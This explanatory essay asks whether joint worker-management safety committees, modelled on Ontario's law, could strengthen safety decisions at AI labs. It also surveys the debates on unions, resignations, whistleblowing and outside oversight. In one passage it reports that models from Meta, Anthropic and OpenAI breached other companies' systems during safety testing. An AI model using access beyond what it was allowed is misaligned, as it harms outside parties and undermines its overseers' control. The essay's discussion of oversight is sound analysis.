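# Could joint worker-management safety committees strengthen safety governance at AI labs?

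## Joint safety committees and how AI labs decide on safety today

A joint worker-management safety committee, or joint committee, is a standing body of worker representatives and managers that deals with safety in one workplace or company. Workers or their union choose the worker representatives, and management chooses the other members. Many countries require employers above a certain size to have one. The committees mostly discuss physical hazards, such as machinery, chemicals, dust, wiring and falls.

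AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, also have safety bodies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Each also has people who read the test results and decide whether to release a model. Whether employees should elect some of those people, roughly as workers at a paper mill elect their safety representatives, depends a good deal on what powers a joint committee would have. Management might have to answer the committee in writing, or might only send it a copy of the decision afterwards.

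### The joint committee in Ontario's law

Ontario, Canada's most populous province, has a joint committee law specific enough to serve as the model case. The rules are in section 9 of the Government of Ontario's *Occupational Health and Safety Act* (1990). (The Act came into force in 1979; 1990 is the year of a later consolidation.)

In Ontario, an employer must set up a joint committee at any workplace that regularly has twenty or more workers, and at smaller ones where a regulation on designated substances (toxic materials whose use the province controls) applies. The threshold applies to each workplace, so a firm with three large sites normally has three committees, although the labour minister can permit one committee to cover several sites. Most workplaces with more than five workers but no committee have a single worker representative instead, according to the Government of Ontario's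 guide *Part II administration*.

The committee needs at least two members at a workplace with fewer than fifty workers, and at least four at one with fifty or more. At least half must be workers at the site who have no managerial functions, so managers can never outnumber the worker representatives. The union selects these representatives, or their fellow workers do if there is no union. The employer must fill the remaining seats with managers, so it cannot appoint consultants or friendly junior staff. Each side names a co-chair.

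Under the membership rules, a member who stops working at the site also leaves the committee, so dismissing a troublesome representative would also remove them from the committee. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on the Act's separate ban on retaliation, which means punishing workers for using their safety rights.

The committee meets at least once every three months. The Government of Ontario's *Working for Workers Five Act, 2024* (2024) removed the requirement to meet "at the workplace" in October 2024, which presumably allows video calls. Members receive their normal pay for meetings and for at least an hour of preparation before each one. A worker representative inspects the site every month where practical. The committee can also ask the employer for information about hazards and safety tests of equipment or materials, and a worker representative may attend the start of a test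 to check that the method is sound.

The committee makes recommendations to the employer. Suppose the worker representatives at a sixty-person furniture plant think the dust extraction is failing. If the whole committee agrees, it writes to the employer. If the managers on the committee disagree, and the members have tried in good faith to reach consensus, the worker co-chair can send the recommendation alone. Either co-chair has had that power since 2012, so managers cannot block a recommendation by withholding their consent. The employer must reply in writing within twenty-one days, with a timetable for whatever it accepts and reasons for whatever it rejects.

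The employer may reject all of the committee's recommendations. Section 9 does not let a joint committee spend money or give orders. The Act's stronger powers, such as a worker's right to refuse dangerous work and the authority of specially trained members to stop it, are separate from the employer's duty to reply. The pressure on the employer comes mostly from the written record. The committee has to keep minutes and make them available to government inspectors, who can issue orders. If an employer dismisses the dust complaint and someone later falls ill, an inspector can read the employer's written explanation.

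### Where the idea came from

Joint committees are older than these statutes, but two public inquiries in the 1970s did much to put them into law. In Britain, a committee under Lord Robens, who had run the National Coal Board, reported in 1972. Robens found too much detailed regulation, much of it out of date, and argued that responsibility for safety belongs first to those who create the risks and those who work alongside them. He also believed that managers and workers want much the same thing on safety, far more than on pay, so they would have little to bargain over.

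Ontario's version began with a 1974 strike by uranium miners at Elliot Lake over lung disease. The province appointed a royal commission on safety in mines under the engineer James Ham, whose 1976 report recommended giving miners a formal part in finding and checking hazards. Ham called the underlying principle the "internal responsibility system", a term still in official use. Under this principle, everyone in a workplace, from the chief executive to the newest hire, shares the duty to keep it safe, and the state mainly checks that the system works. The Government of Ontario counts a strong internal responsibility system among the main purposes of its Act.

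The design rests on the assumptions that workers see hazards early, because they work next to them, and that workers have a reason to speak up even when it is awkward, because they bear those hazards. There are exceptions, such as radon, which miners cannot see and someone has to measure with an instrument. But both assumptions are roughly right in a mine or a sawmill, and they explain why the legislature was willing to give half the seats to people who may have no background in engineering or toxicology.

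### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results. The *Preparedness Framework*, the safety policy OpenAI adopted in April 2025, describes the group as an internal, cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders. Senior management appoints its members. The group assesses models against two capability thresholds. A model at "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI undertakes not to release it without sufficient safeguards. A model at "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards while the model is still in development.

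The group can then recommend release, or ask for more testing or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. What the company calls OpenAI Leadership, in effect the chief executive or a delegate, makes the final decision to approve or reject the recommendation. This is similar to Ontario, where the employer also makes the final decision. But the published summaries of OpenAI's process describe no counterpart to Ontario's worker co-chair, who is chosen by colleagues and can raise a dissent that management must answer.

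OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a board committee that sits above the executives. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) records that the company announced the committee in May 2024 and gave it oversight of major model releases. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until it was satisfied on safety. Its members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business.

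OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European legal requirements, keeps the same structure and adds the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited as overseers for the European Union. It lists who may propose changes to the framework: the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. Ordinary employees are not on the list, but the section on incidents includes "employee escalation" among the ways OpenAI might detect a problem, alongside automated monitoring and user complaints. The company wants staff to report hazards but has not given them a formal role in deciding how to respond.

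### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic organises its decisions around a Risk Report, which it has committed to publishing every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated July 2026, the report covers every model the company has released, plus internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. In-house specialists draft the report, and colleagues then comment on it, with specific instructions to look for weak methods and missing evidence.

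The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is good enough and on any training or release plans that follow from it. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. The trustees choose their own successors.

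The board and the Trust therefore ordinarily learn of a decision after the executives have made it. They could still intervene, since a board can always replace a chief executive, but the policy does not require their consent. The exception is when a decision to proceed relies heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that AI across the industry may be dangerous but Anthropic's own models add relatively little risk because competitors would create much of the danger anyway. The board and the Trust must then both approve the Risk Report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the February 2026 rewrite, notes that the reports also let Anthropic signal that it considers industry-wide risk unacceptably high even while it proceeds. Requiring board and Trust approval for decisions based on marginal risk seems sensible, because every company in a race can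 make the same argument and nobody inside the company has much reason to resist it.

In April 2026, the Trust also gained the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the final report with nothing removed, and everyone with regular clearance receives a lightly redacted version. (Before July 2026, the policy promised the full text to all regular-clearance staff. Anthropic attributed the change to the company's growth and the sensitivity of some material.) Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. The company promises to protect them from retaliation, and the board gets a quarterly update on what they reported. An Anthropic researcher may well have better access to information than a worker representative at an Ontario factory, who often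 has to ask for it.

However, there is no equivalent of the twenty-one-day deadline for a response. Comments on a draft Risk Report accompany it up to the board, but nobody has to tell the commenters which points the executives accepted or why they rejected the rest. The commenters also speak only for themselves.

Anthropic can also change its own rules. It had issued nine versions of the policy by July 2026, five of them that year. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. Some revisions tightened the policy, for example by giving the Trust new powers. By contrast, an Ontario employer that wants to change section 9 has to persuade the legislature.

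### Google DeepMind, and the question of staff seats

Google DeepMind is part of Google, so the board above it is that of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and it has no trust like Anthropic's. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, as Google revised it in 2025, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" goes on general release only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" finds that its safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low) is adequate. The framework's examples of such bodies include Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council, which are internal groups under senior company figures. This is vaguer than what OpenAI and Anthropic publish, because an outsider cannot tell in advance which council will rule on a given model. Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 in a wider reshuffle (Nolan,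 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

None of the three companies' frameworks includes a seat that employees fill by election or through a union, on the review groups or on the bodies above them.

Employees do take part in these decisions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of employees, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a member of its staff. Some of these people probably know more about the hazards than any elected colleague would. Under Ontario's rules, though, most of them would count as managers, or at least as management's choice. They hold their positions at the discretion of executives who also have a product to ship, so an adviser who recommends against a launch is advising someone who can replace them. An employer in Ontario can also remove a worker representative by dismissing them, but the Act bans retaliation, and the workers or their union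 choose the successor.

### The White House Accord

The newest layer of AI safety governance is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026. It is a set of voluntary commitments by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarised the commitments as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms more critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

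The Accord originally had no deadlines. They were added on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has agreed that by 31 December 2026 it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

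The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary. Much of the list is also not new for two of the signatories. OpenAI has had a board committee on safety since 2024, and Anthropic has already committed to commissioning an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its own procedures. How much the Accord adds will depend on what the auditors get to see and whether anyone publishes their findings, neither of which is settled by the dates.

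The way AI labs handle safety today partly resembles Ham's internal responsibility system. In both, the company manages safety and outsiders check that it has a working system for doing so. Ontario also has inspectors who can read the committee's minutes and issue orders, and it reserves half the committee's seats for workers. The AI commitments with dates attached include neither of these provisions. They call for an internal team and let each company decide who joins it.

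### Whose safety the committee protects

A joint committee in Ontario exists to identify dangers "to workers" and to recommend improvements in the health and safety "of workers". The Act covers offices as well as factories, so an AI lab with twenty people in a Toronto office would ordinarily need a committee already. That committee can take up the fire exits, the wiring or a case of harassment. But if the staff discover that their new model gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon, section 9 gives the committee no obvious standing to discuss it, except on the strained argument that the staff might be among the victims.

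The labs wrote their frameworks mainly with outsider harm in mind, meaning harm to people who do not work for the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes among systemic risks the chance that a model will materially contribute to more than fifty deaths, or to a billion dollars in losses, in a single incident. The routes it considers are cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control over the model. Nearly everyone who would suffer in those scenarios works outside OpenAI. Milder forms of outsider harm have already happened. Nolan reported that in August 2026 Meta became the third major lab, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing.

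Lab employees probably do see such hazards first, because they build the models and run the tests, and some of them read the full results months before any regulator might. But unlike a miner, who has to keep breathing dusty air if he doesn't report a broken fan, a researcher who keeps quiet about a dangerous capability is generally no worse off than any other member of the public. The company whose systems Meta's model entered had no representative inside Meta, and a joint committee like those in Ontario would not have given it one.

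## The main views on giving lab employees a formal role

Most of the public argument about lab employees concerns bigger steps than joint committees. Some people want staff to share control of the company, and others want them to unionize or resign in protest. The labs have mostly wanted staff to report concerns and leave decisions to management. Nearly everyone involved accepts that researchers see much that outsiders don't, but people disagree about what researchers should be able to do with that knowledge, and so about whether a few elected seats on a safety committee would be a useful start or a distraction.

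### Sharing authority inside the company

In *Ethical and Safe AI Development* (2025), Isabelle Ferreras, a sociologist at the University of Louvain, argues that outside regulation can't make AI safe unless AI workers also hold power inside the companies. She says AI changes constantly, and the people who build it learn what a new model can do long before any official does. Regulators who act early may therefore stifle good work along with bad, while those who wait will probably end up with rules that suit the companies, a problem known as regulatory capture. Even a well-chosen rule takes time to write and put into force, and the companies carry on in the meantime.

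Ferreras doesn't expect whistleblowers to fill the gap. The law may protect an employee who speaks out, but a company can offer departing staff a generous payment along with a non-disclosure agreement, and she thinks such deals will offset the protection.

Ferreras contrasts AI with cars. A car has a settled use, and outsiders can write rules for it, such as requiring seat belts. AI developers keep revising both what a model is for and how it works, so a rule written for last year's model may not cover the decision that matters this year. She concludes that each such decision has to be checked inside the company when it is made. She thinks employees are the right people to do this, because they know the technology best and bring ethical concerns that the public would want to see in the design.

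Ferreras proposes giving companies a second governing body, an arrangement she calls economic bicameralism. Investors would keep their board, and workers, whom she calls "labour investors", would elect their own chamber. The two chambers would jointly choose the company's top managers, and either could veto the main strategic decisions. She compares today's corporation to a Britain with a House of Lords but no House of Commons.

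No existing arrangement goes as far, except in worker-owned companies. European works councils have a right to be informed and consulted on certain issues. In large German companies, workers elect half of the supervisory board, which oversees the executives, but the investors choose its chair, who has the deciding vote.

Suppose a lab wants to release a model that many of its own testers think is unsafe. In Ontario, the worker co-chair could object, and management would have to reply in writing. In a company built on Ferreras's plan, the workers' chamber could block the release if it counted as a main strategic decision, which Ferreras doesn't settle. Even if it didn't count, executives who need the workers' votes to keep their jobs would probably hesitate to release the model.

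She would keep regulation. She expects companies with a workers' chamber to cooperate more with governments, which would make it easier for governments to set limits on them.

Some of Ferreras's argument fits the labs badly. She describes maximising shareholder value as management's only stated duty, which is too simple for Anthropic, which has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, and for OpenAI, which is controlled by a nonprofit. (She answers that OpenAI dropped its early move away from profit once the scale of the potential profit became clear.) The larger problem is that employees' knowledge alone doesn't justify a veto. If staff know the most, that is a good reason to give them information and a hearing. A veto also requires reason to believe that they would use it roughly as the public would want, and Ferreras offers no evidence about how a chamber of lab employees would vote.

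### Bargaining power first

A workers' chamber would need either new legislation or shareholders willing to give up control. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* (November 2026) that lab staff already have bargaining power, because few people can build the most capable models. If those people organise, he argues, they are scarce enough to make the companies negotiate.

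OpenAI's staff have shown that kind of strength without a union. After the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he was reinstated. He returned, and most of the old board left. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes the directors who replaced them as more business-minded. The episode shows that lab employees can make a company reverse a major decision within days. But in this case they defeated the body responsible for overseeing the chief executive, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to use the same strength for safety.

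If one company's researchers refuse to build something, management can say that a competitor will build it instead, so the refusal costs the company money and protects nobody. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *Can “Superintelligence” Researcher Unions Decentralize AI Power?* that Alexander also thinks this standard excuse would be less convincing if unions at enough companies boycotted the same work together.

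Project Maven shows what can happen without that coordination. Google employees campaigned against this Pentagon AI contract, and Google didn't renew it in 2019. Palantir, a defence and data company, then took it over, according to Garrison Lovely in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (May 2026). A joint committee at a single lab, however strong its powers, also couldn't stop another company from taking over the work.

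Lovely also gives a reason to seek bargaining power before setting up a committee. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed that an independent ethics board would govern any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. The board met only once, in 2015. DeepMind's founders tried to break away in 2017, but stayed after Google raised pay and stock awards for them and their staff. Nobody had both the power and the will to insist that the board meet again. Even without a union, a statute like Ontario's, which makes committee meetings compulsory, might have forced another meeting, but no such statute covered the agreement.

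Informal pressure from employees has a poor recent record. Lovely writes that Google fired 50 employees in 2024 who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. In early 2026, nearly 1,000 Google employees and over 100 from OpenAI signed a letter against letting the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Over 600 Google employees later asked their chief executive to keep the company's AI out of classified work, but Google still made a deal to allow it.

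With a union, staff could negotiate over the scope of their technical work. Steinhorn's example is a demand for verified disclosure of how a company allocates its computing power, which the AI forecaster Eli Lifland has proposed as a way to help pace AI development. A joint committee could be another term in the agreement, with deadlines that management would have to keep. (Google DeepMind's London staff, who are due to vote on a union, have already asked for an independent ethics body.)

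Steinhorn turns to unions partly because she finds the alternatives weak. Companies now pay $200,000 to $400,000 for ethics roles, but one adviser can do little against a sales target. She also notes that the seven founders of Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, can vote together as a block of 50.1 per cent. Her account overstates how freely the founders can act because it leaves out the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it shows how little control ordinary staff have.

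Steinhorn concedes that a company might find less gifted people to do the work, and that not every researcher cares enough about the public to stop production. A commenter on *Unions for AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that if safety-minded researchers move to the most safety-minded company, fewer remain at its rivals, where a union will then do less for safety. This is a particular problem for Alexander's plan, because a boycott across companies needs support at the least careful one. American labour law is another limit, because employers' duty to bargain over pay and conditions is much clearer than any duty to bargain over what they make.

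Lovely himself doubts that staff can stop labs from trying to automate AI research, the goal that matters most to their employers, though he thinks they have a lot of influence over whether a lab signs a Pentagon contract. If the labs succeed in automating research, they will be able to replace their scarcest employees with computer chips, and workers will lose their leverage. In May, Lovely thought this wouldn't happen until after the end of 2026. On his account, anyone who wants to turn bargaining power into a lasting institution should do it soon.

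### Leaving, and saying why

A union is only useful for safety if the people who care about safety stay. Several prominent critics want them to go.

Alexander calls this position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and argues against it in *Against SURA*. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition in full. It covers companies, employees and countries that are "alignment-pilled", meaning convinced that it is both vital and difficult to make powerful AI pursue the goals people intend. Under SURA, such a company should stop even if it expects its rivals to race on. Such an employee should quit, even from a safety job and even if the employer is better than its competitors. Such a country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress without waiting for others.

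In the best-known recent departure, senior Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon quit in September 2026 over the risk that self-improving AI might lead to human extinction. Others had left AI labs with similar warnings, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time key staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

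In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) admits he thought little of the news at first. He says it became a huge national story after a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So the "raise awareness" half of SURA can work, though Coxon may have had lucky timing. In May 2024, OpenAI lost its co-founder Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike, who led a team working on the control of future AI, and several other safety staff. Soon afterwards, Platformer found that most employees still seemed content and that jobs at the company were still highly sought after.

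A month after Coxon left, Yoshua Bengio (2026), one of the scientists behind modern AI, made a broader appeal in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, addressing the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He wrote that he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing research he loved, and he asked them to consider whether they were doing the same. He granted that they had real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources the public lacks. But he judged that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship.

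The companies usually argue that if they don't build such AI first, somebody worse will, whether China or an American rival. Bengio rejects this, arguing that neither country and none of the companies is ready to build it safely. He also doesn't expect sufficient regulation in time. He would like people who leave the companies to consider groups such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. As its founder, he has an interest in their decision, but he is also offering them another place to work.

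Alexander's objection concerns what happens if the campaign fails. As Mowshowitz summarises it, Alexander sorts strategies into Plan A, working for a global pause, and Plan C, everything else. He prefers Plan A but thinks it probably won't happen, so a large share of humanity's good outcomes would have to come through Plan C. Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes that plan in *Contra Scott on SURA*. The safety-minded companies build as large a lead as they can. When AI is about to become truly dangerous, they agree to pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe, which they release at the last possible moment before the other companies catch up. For this to work, the companies in front need leaders and staff who care about safety, and SURA would remove them. Alexander thinks SURA would make even Plan A less likely.

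Decker (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, reaches a similar conclusion by way of costs. Monitoring a model during training and delaying when something looks risky are both expensive, and only a company with a lead can afford them. If the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up, and everybody would take more risks. Decker is much less worried than the others, since he sees no realistic route to human extinction for at least three years. (The technology company Mechanize sponsored the post, although Decker says his views are independent.)

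Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responds to Alexander by drawing on Alexander's older essays, in which he urged people to fight with methods that favour whoever is right, such as honest debate, and to avoid methods that work equally well for anyone, such as force. Buterin thinks Plan C fails this test. Its supporters reason that AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys, so they should build it first. He sees no functional difference between that argument and the cruder nationalist case for racing. Anthropic's marginal risk analysis has the same problem. Buterin says he has only medium confidence in all of this.

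Alexander replied that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He objects only to the better side giving up when bargaining fails. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander as saying he wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, or ask a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. In one of Pace's own comparisons, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens decides to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy later. Pace asks whether the government should reward the citizens if it manages to stop the cartels.

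The comparisons differ mainly over whether the better side's own project is dangerous. Ukraine can defend itself without causing what everyone fears, but the citizens' coup is itself an example of what they fear. A good deal therefore depends on how likely a careful lab is to lose control of its own model, which we can't determine by analogy.

Mowshowitz disagrees with Alexander but concedes more to him than Buterin does. He agrees that a global pause may well fail and that the world should prepare for that, and he calls this Alexander's strongest point. He doubts that an individual resignation harms Plan C much. Some people can leave and raise the alarm while others stay and prepare, and each group may help the other. The Anthropic staff who endorsed Coxon's warning from inside the company are a fair example.

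*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause that keeps staff employed, and accuses Alexander of attacking the weakest form of the idea. One lab halts its work on new capabilities, defines the halt to suit its own teams, and moves staff to product work or alignment research. If other companies don't follow, it resumes training. Irving thinks this may be easier to obtain than the mutual deals Alexander prefers, because a company that promises to pause if others do must act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies rarely do.

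The dispute over a joint committee depends partly on who would remain at the lab to vote. If the most worried researchers resign, their less worried colleagues will elect the worker representatives. But Coxon described a mood of near resignation among those who stayed, who kept their heads down and tried to make their own piece of the work safe. A committee might give these people some influence over the rest of the work. It might also give them a comfortable reason to keep building something they believe is dangerous. A follower of Bengio would presumably worry more about that.

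### Management decides and outsiders check

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". They wrote that the companies hold a great deal of private information about their systems' risks but have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, only weak duties to share the information with governments, and no duty to share it with the public. They argued that staff could share this information, but broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except their employer. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, they added, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

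Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* reports that the signatories asked companies not to use agreements to silence criticism about risk, and not to retaliate against anyone who goes public with risk-related confidential information after other routes have failed. They also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism and to set up an anonymous route for raising concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation. The signatories accepted that, once an adequate anonymous route existed, staff should try it before going public.

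Ferreras wants workers to govern the company, and she quotes the letter in support of her plan. But the letter's signatories asked to be heard outside the company and did not ask for seats or votes. They also doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would be enough, though they may have been thinking only of structures that leave investors in charge.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that employees could already raise concerns through an anonymous integrity hotline, their managers, leadership office hours or questions to the board. OpenAI also had a Safety and Security Committee, which board members and the company's own safety leaders then ran together. (The committee now consists of directors, which makes it more independent of management, but it still has no elected staff.) The spokesperson said that debate was crucial but that the company also had to keep its technology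 confidential, because a leak could help malicious actors, including countries trying to overtake the United States. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had a commercial reason to be careful, since 92 per cent of the Fortune 500 used its tools and would not do so if the models were unsafe.

The confidentiality point is serious, because a committee that reads dangerous test results increases the number of people who could leak them. The commercial point is weaker for the hazards that the safety frameworks address, such as a model that could help a stranger make a pathogen. Business customers have much less reason to notice that hazard than to notice a chatbot inventing invoices.

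In 2024, OpenAI's answer to its staff relied mainly on internal channels, although the spokesperson added that the company had been among the first to call for government regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since put much more emphasis on outside oversight. He opposes a general pause, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

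This plan partly answers Ferreras's main complaint about regulators. An evaluator based at the lab should learn of a new capability almost as soon as the staff do and, unlike the researchers, would work for the public. Someone inside Meta would have had a duty to consider the company whose systems Meta's model entered. Many lab employees seem to want government to act as well, since about a thousand of them petitioned Washington for regulation in July 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*).

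David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, had already answered the same charge when critics made it against earlier calls to slow down. He pointed out that lab leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect, and that experts with no company ties are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster from AI at 10 per cent or more. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but it doesn't show that the rules would work or that they wouldn't benefit Anthropic.

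The harder problem for this view is that outside evaluators and hotlines both rely on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026, three people whom OpenAI had recently fired said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI disputes this and says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information (Huo 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Either account may be right, but colleagues deciding whether to speak up can't easily tell which when management both runs the reporting channels and decides what counts as mishandling. Government evaluators inside the lab could help, if staff were free to talk to them.

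A joint committee could fit into this arrangement. Ontario already combines such committees with government inspectors. A manager might still object that elected representatives would slow decisions, spread secrets, and add little to what professional evaluators find.

### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to five questions, and ordinary workplaces offer evidence on most of them.

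1. Do joint committees reduce injuries, even in the mines and factories for which legislatures designed them? If they do little there, Ferreras's case for worker authority loses one of its natural supports, and the managers' doubts look stronger.
2. Which powers does a committee need, and how do committees fail when they have them? Ferreras wants a veto, while Ontario makes do with a written reply.
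3. Can a body of employees protect people outside the company? Amodei's plan gives that job to outside evaluators, and Ferreras trusts the workers with it.
4. Would lab staff use a formal role for safety? OpenAI's employees rallied behind their chief executive in 2023, and some of Anthropic's endorsed Coxon's warning in 2026.
5. What does the law allow, and what does it already require? The answer determines whether staff could win a committee by bargaining for it, or would have to wait for management or a legislature to grant one.

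## Do joint committees reduce injuries?

Factories are the easiest place to look for an effect of joint committees because injuries there are common enough to count, but researchers still disagree about how large the effect is. The most widely repeated figure, that union safety committees halve injuries, comes from an analysis that a later team couldn't reproduce.

The ideal study would give committees to a random half of several hundred similar workplaces and count injuries in both halves for some years. Researchers have done something close to this for government inspections. Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency chose workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by about 9 per cent relative to similar ones the agency hadn't picked (Levine 2012). Nobody seems to have run such a trial on joint committees. The evidence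 on committees comes from surveys, changes in the law and an insurance discount, all of which leave room for other explanations.

### What the realist review found

*Effectiveness of joint health and safety committees* (Yassi, Lockhart and colleagues, 2013) is still the widest search for studies of committees, covering 31 empirical studies. It is a realist review, which examines how a measure succeeds or fails rather than how well it does on average. Reviewers look in each study for a context, a mechanism and an outcome. The context might be a unionised hospital, the mechanism a trained representative who can see the injury records, and the outcome fewer back injuries among porters. If the same mechanism repeatedly occurs with good outcomes in different contexts, it probably matters.

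Yassi and colleagues found that committees did better when they had the right members, when those members had adequate information, education and training, and when senior managers were committed to the committee. Above all, a committee needed a clear mandate with a broad scope and enough power to carry it out, which could come from legislation, a union or both. A committee that is allowed to discuss only minor problems, such as untidy corridors, and can't get management to respond to them will probably achieve little, even if its members are well trained.

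This is useful to anyone designing a committee, but it doesn't estimate how many injuries a committee prevents. Yassi and colleagues also started from the common belief that a committee is "necessary but not sufficient" and must also be effective. That belief is hard to disprove, because people can call the committee effective if injuries fall, and can usually find a condition it failed to meet if they don't.

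WorkSafe, New Zealand's workplace safety regulator, reasons similarly in its literature review. It accepts that researchers have struggled to show that worker participation improves injury outcomes, but follows the general academic view that participation helps if employers implement it properly. It also cites Popma, a Dutch researcher who judged in 2009 that participation had some positive effect on health and safety, but one that "appears to be marginal". Popma thought employers hadn't yet used its full potential, which may be true, but people can say the same of almost any disappointing policy.

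Yassi and colleagues found few evidence-based details on how to run a committee well, and they called for intervention research, in which researchers change how committees work and measure what happens. According to UBC's *Joint Occupational Health and Safety Committee Systematic Review*, a panel of Canadian experts from government, employers and unions helped them interpret the studies, and they had funding from WorkSafeBC, which both regulates and insures workplaces in British Columbia. These experts know committees well, but many of them presumably also believe that committees work.

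### How a comparison can go wrong

Most of the other studies compare workplaces that have committees with workplaces that don't. Such a comparison could easily show no benefit, or even harm, when committees actually prevent a fifth of injuries.

Dangerous plants are more likely to form committees, which can make committees look harmful. Suppose a foundry has 40 injuries a year per 1,000 workers and an electronics plant has 10. The foundry workers demand a committee, which cuts their rate to 32, while the electronics workers don't form one. A survey the following year would find an injury rate more than three times as high at the plant with a committee. Statisticians can adjust for industry, but not for every hazard that makes workers want a committee. *Effect of State Workplace Safety Laws on Occupational Injury Rates* (Smitha, Kirk and colleagues, 2001) had the same problem with inspections.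 It compared American states and found more injuries where there were more inspections, most likely because the federal safety agency was sending its inspectors to dangerous employers.

Timing can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a committee look more effective than it is. Suppose a plant that averages ten injuries a year has sixteen in a bad year, sets up a committee in response, and has ten the year after. Injuries have fallen by more than a third, but only because an unusually bad year was followed by an average one.

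Good committees raise reporting, so recorded injuries can rise even when actual injuries fall. In a hypothetical warehouse, workers suffer 100 injuries a year but report only half of them, because the forms are a nuisance and supervisors dislike them. If a new committee prevents 20 injuries and persuades workers to report three-quarters of the remaining 80, the official count rises from 50 to 60 even though injuries have fallen by a fifth.

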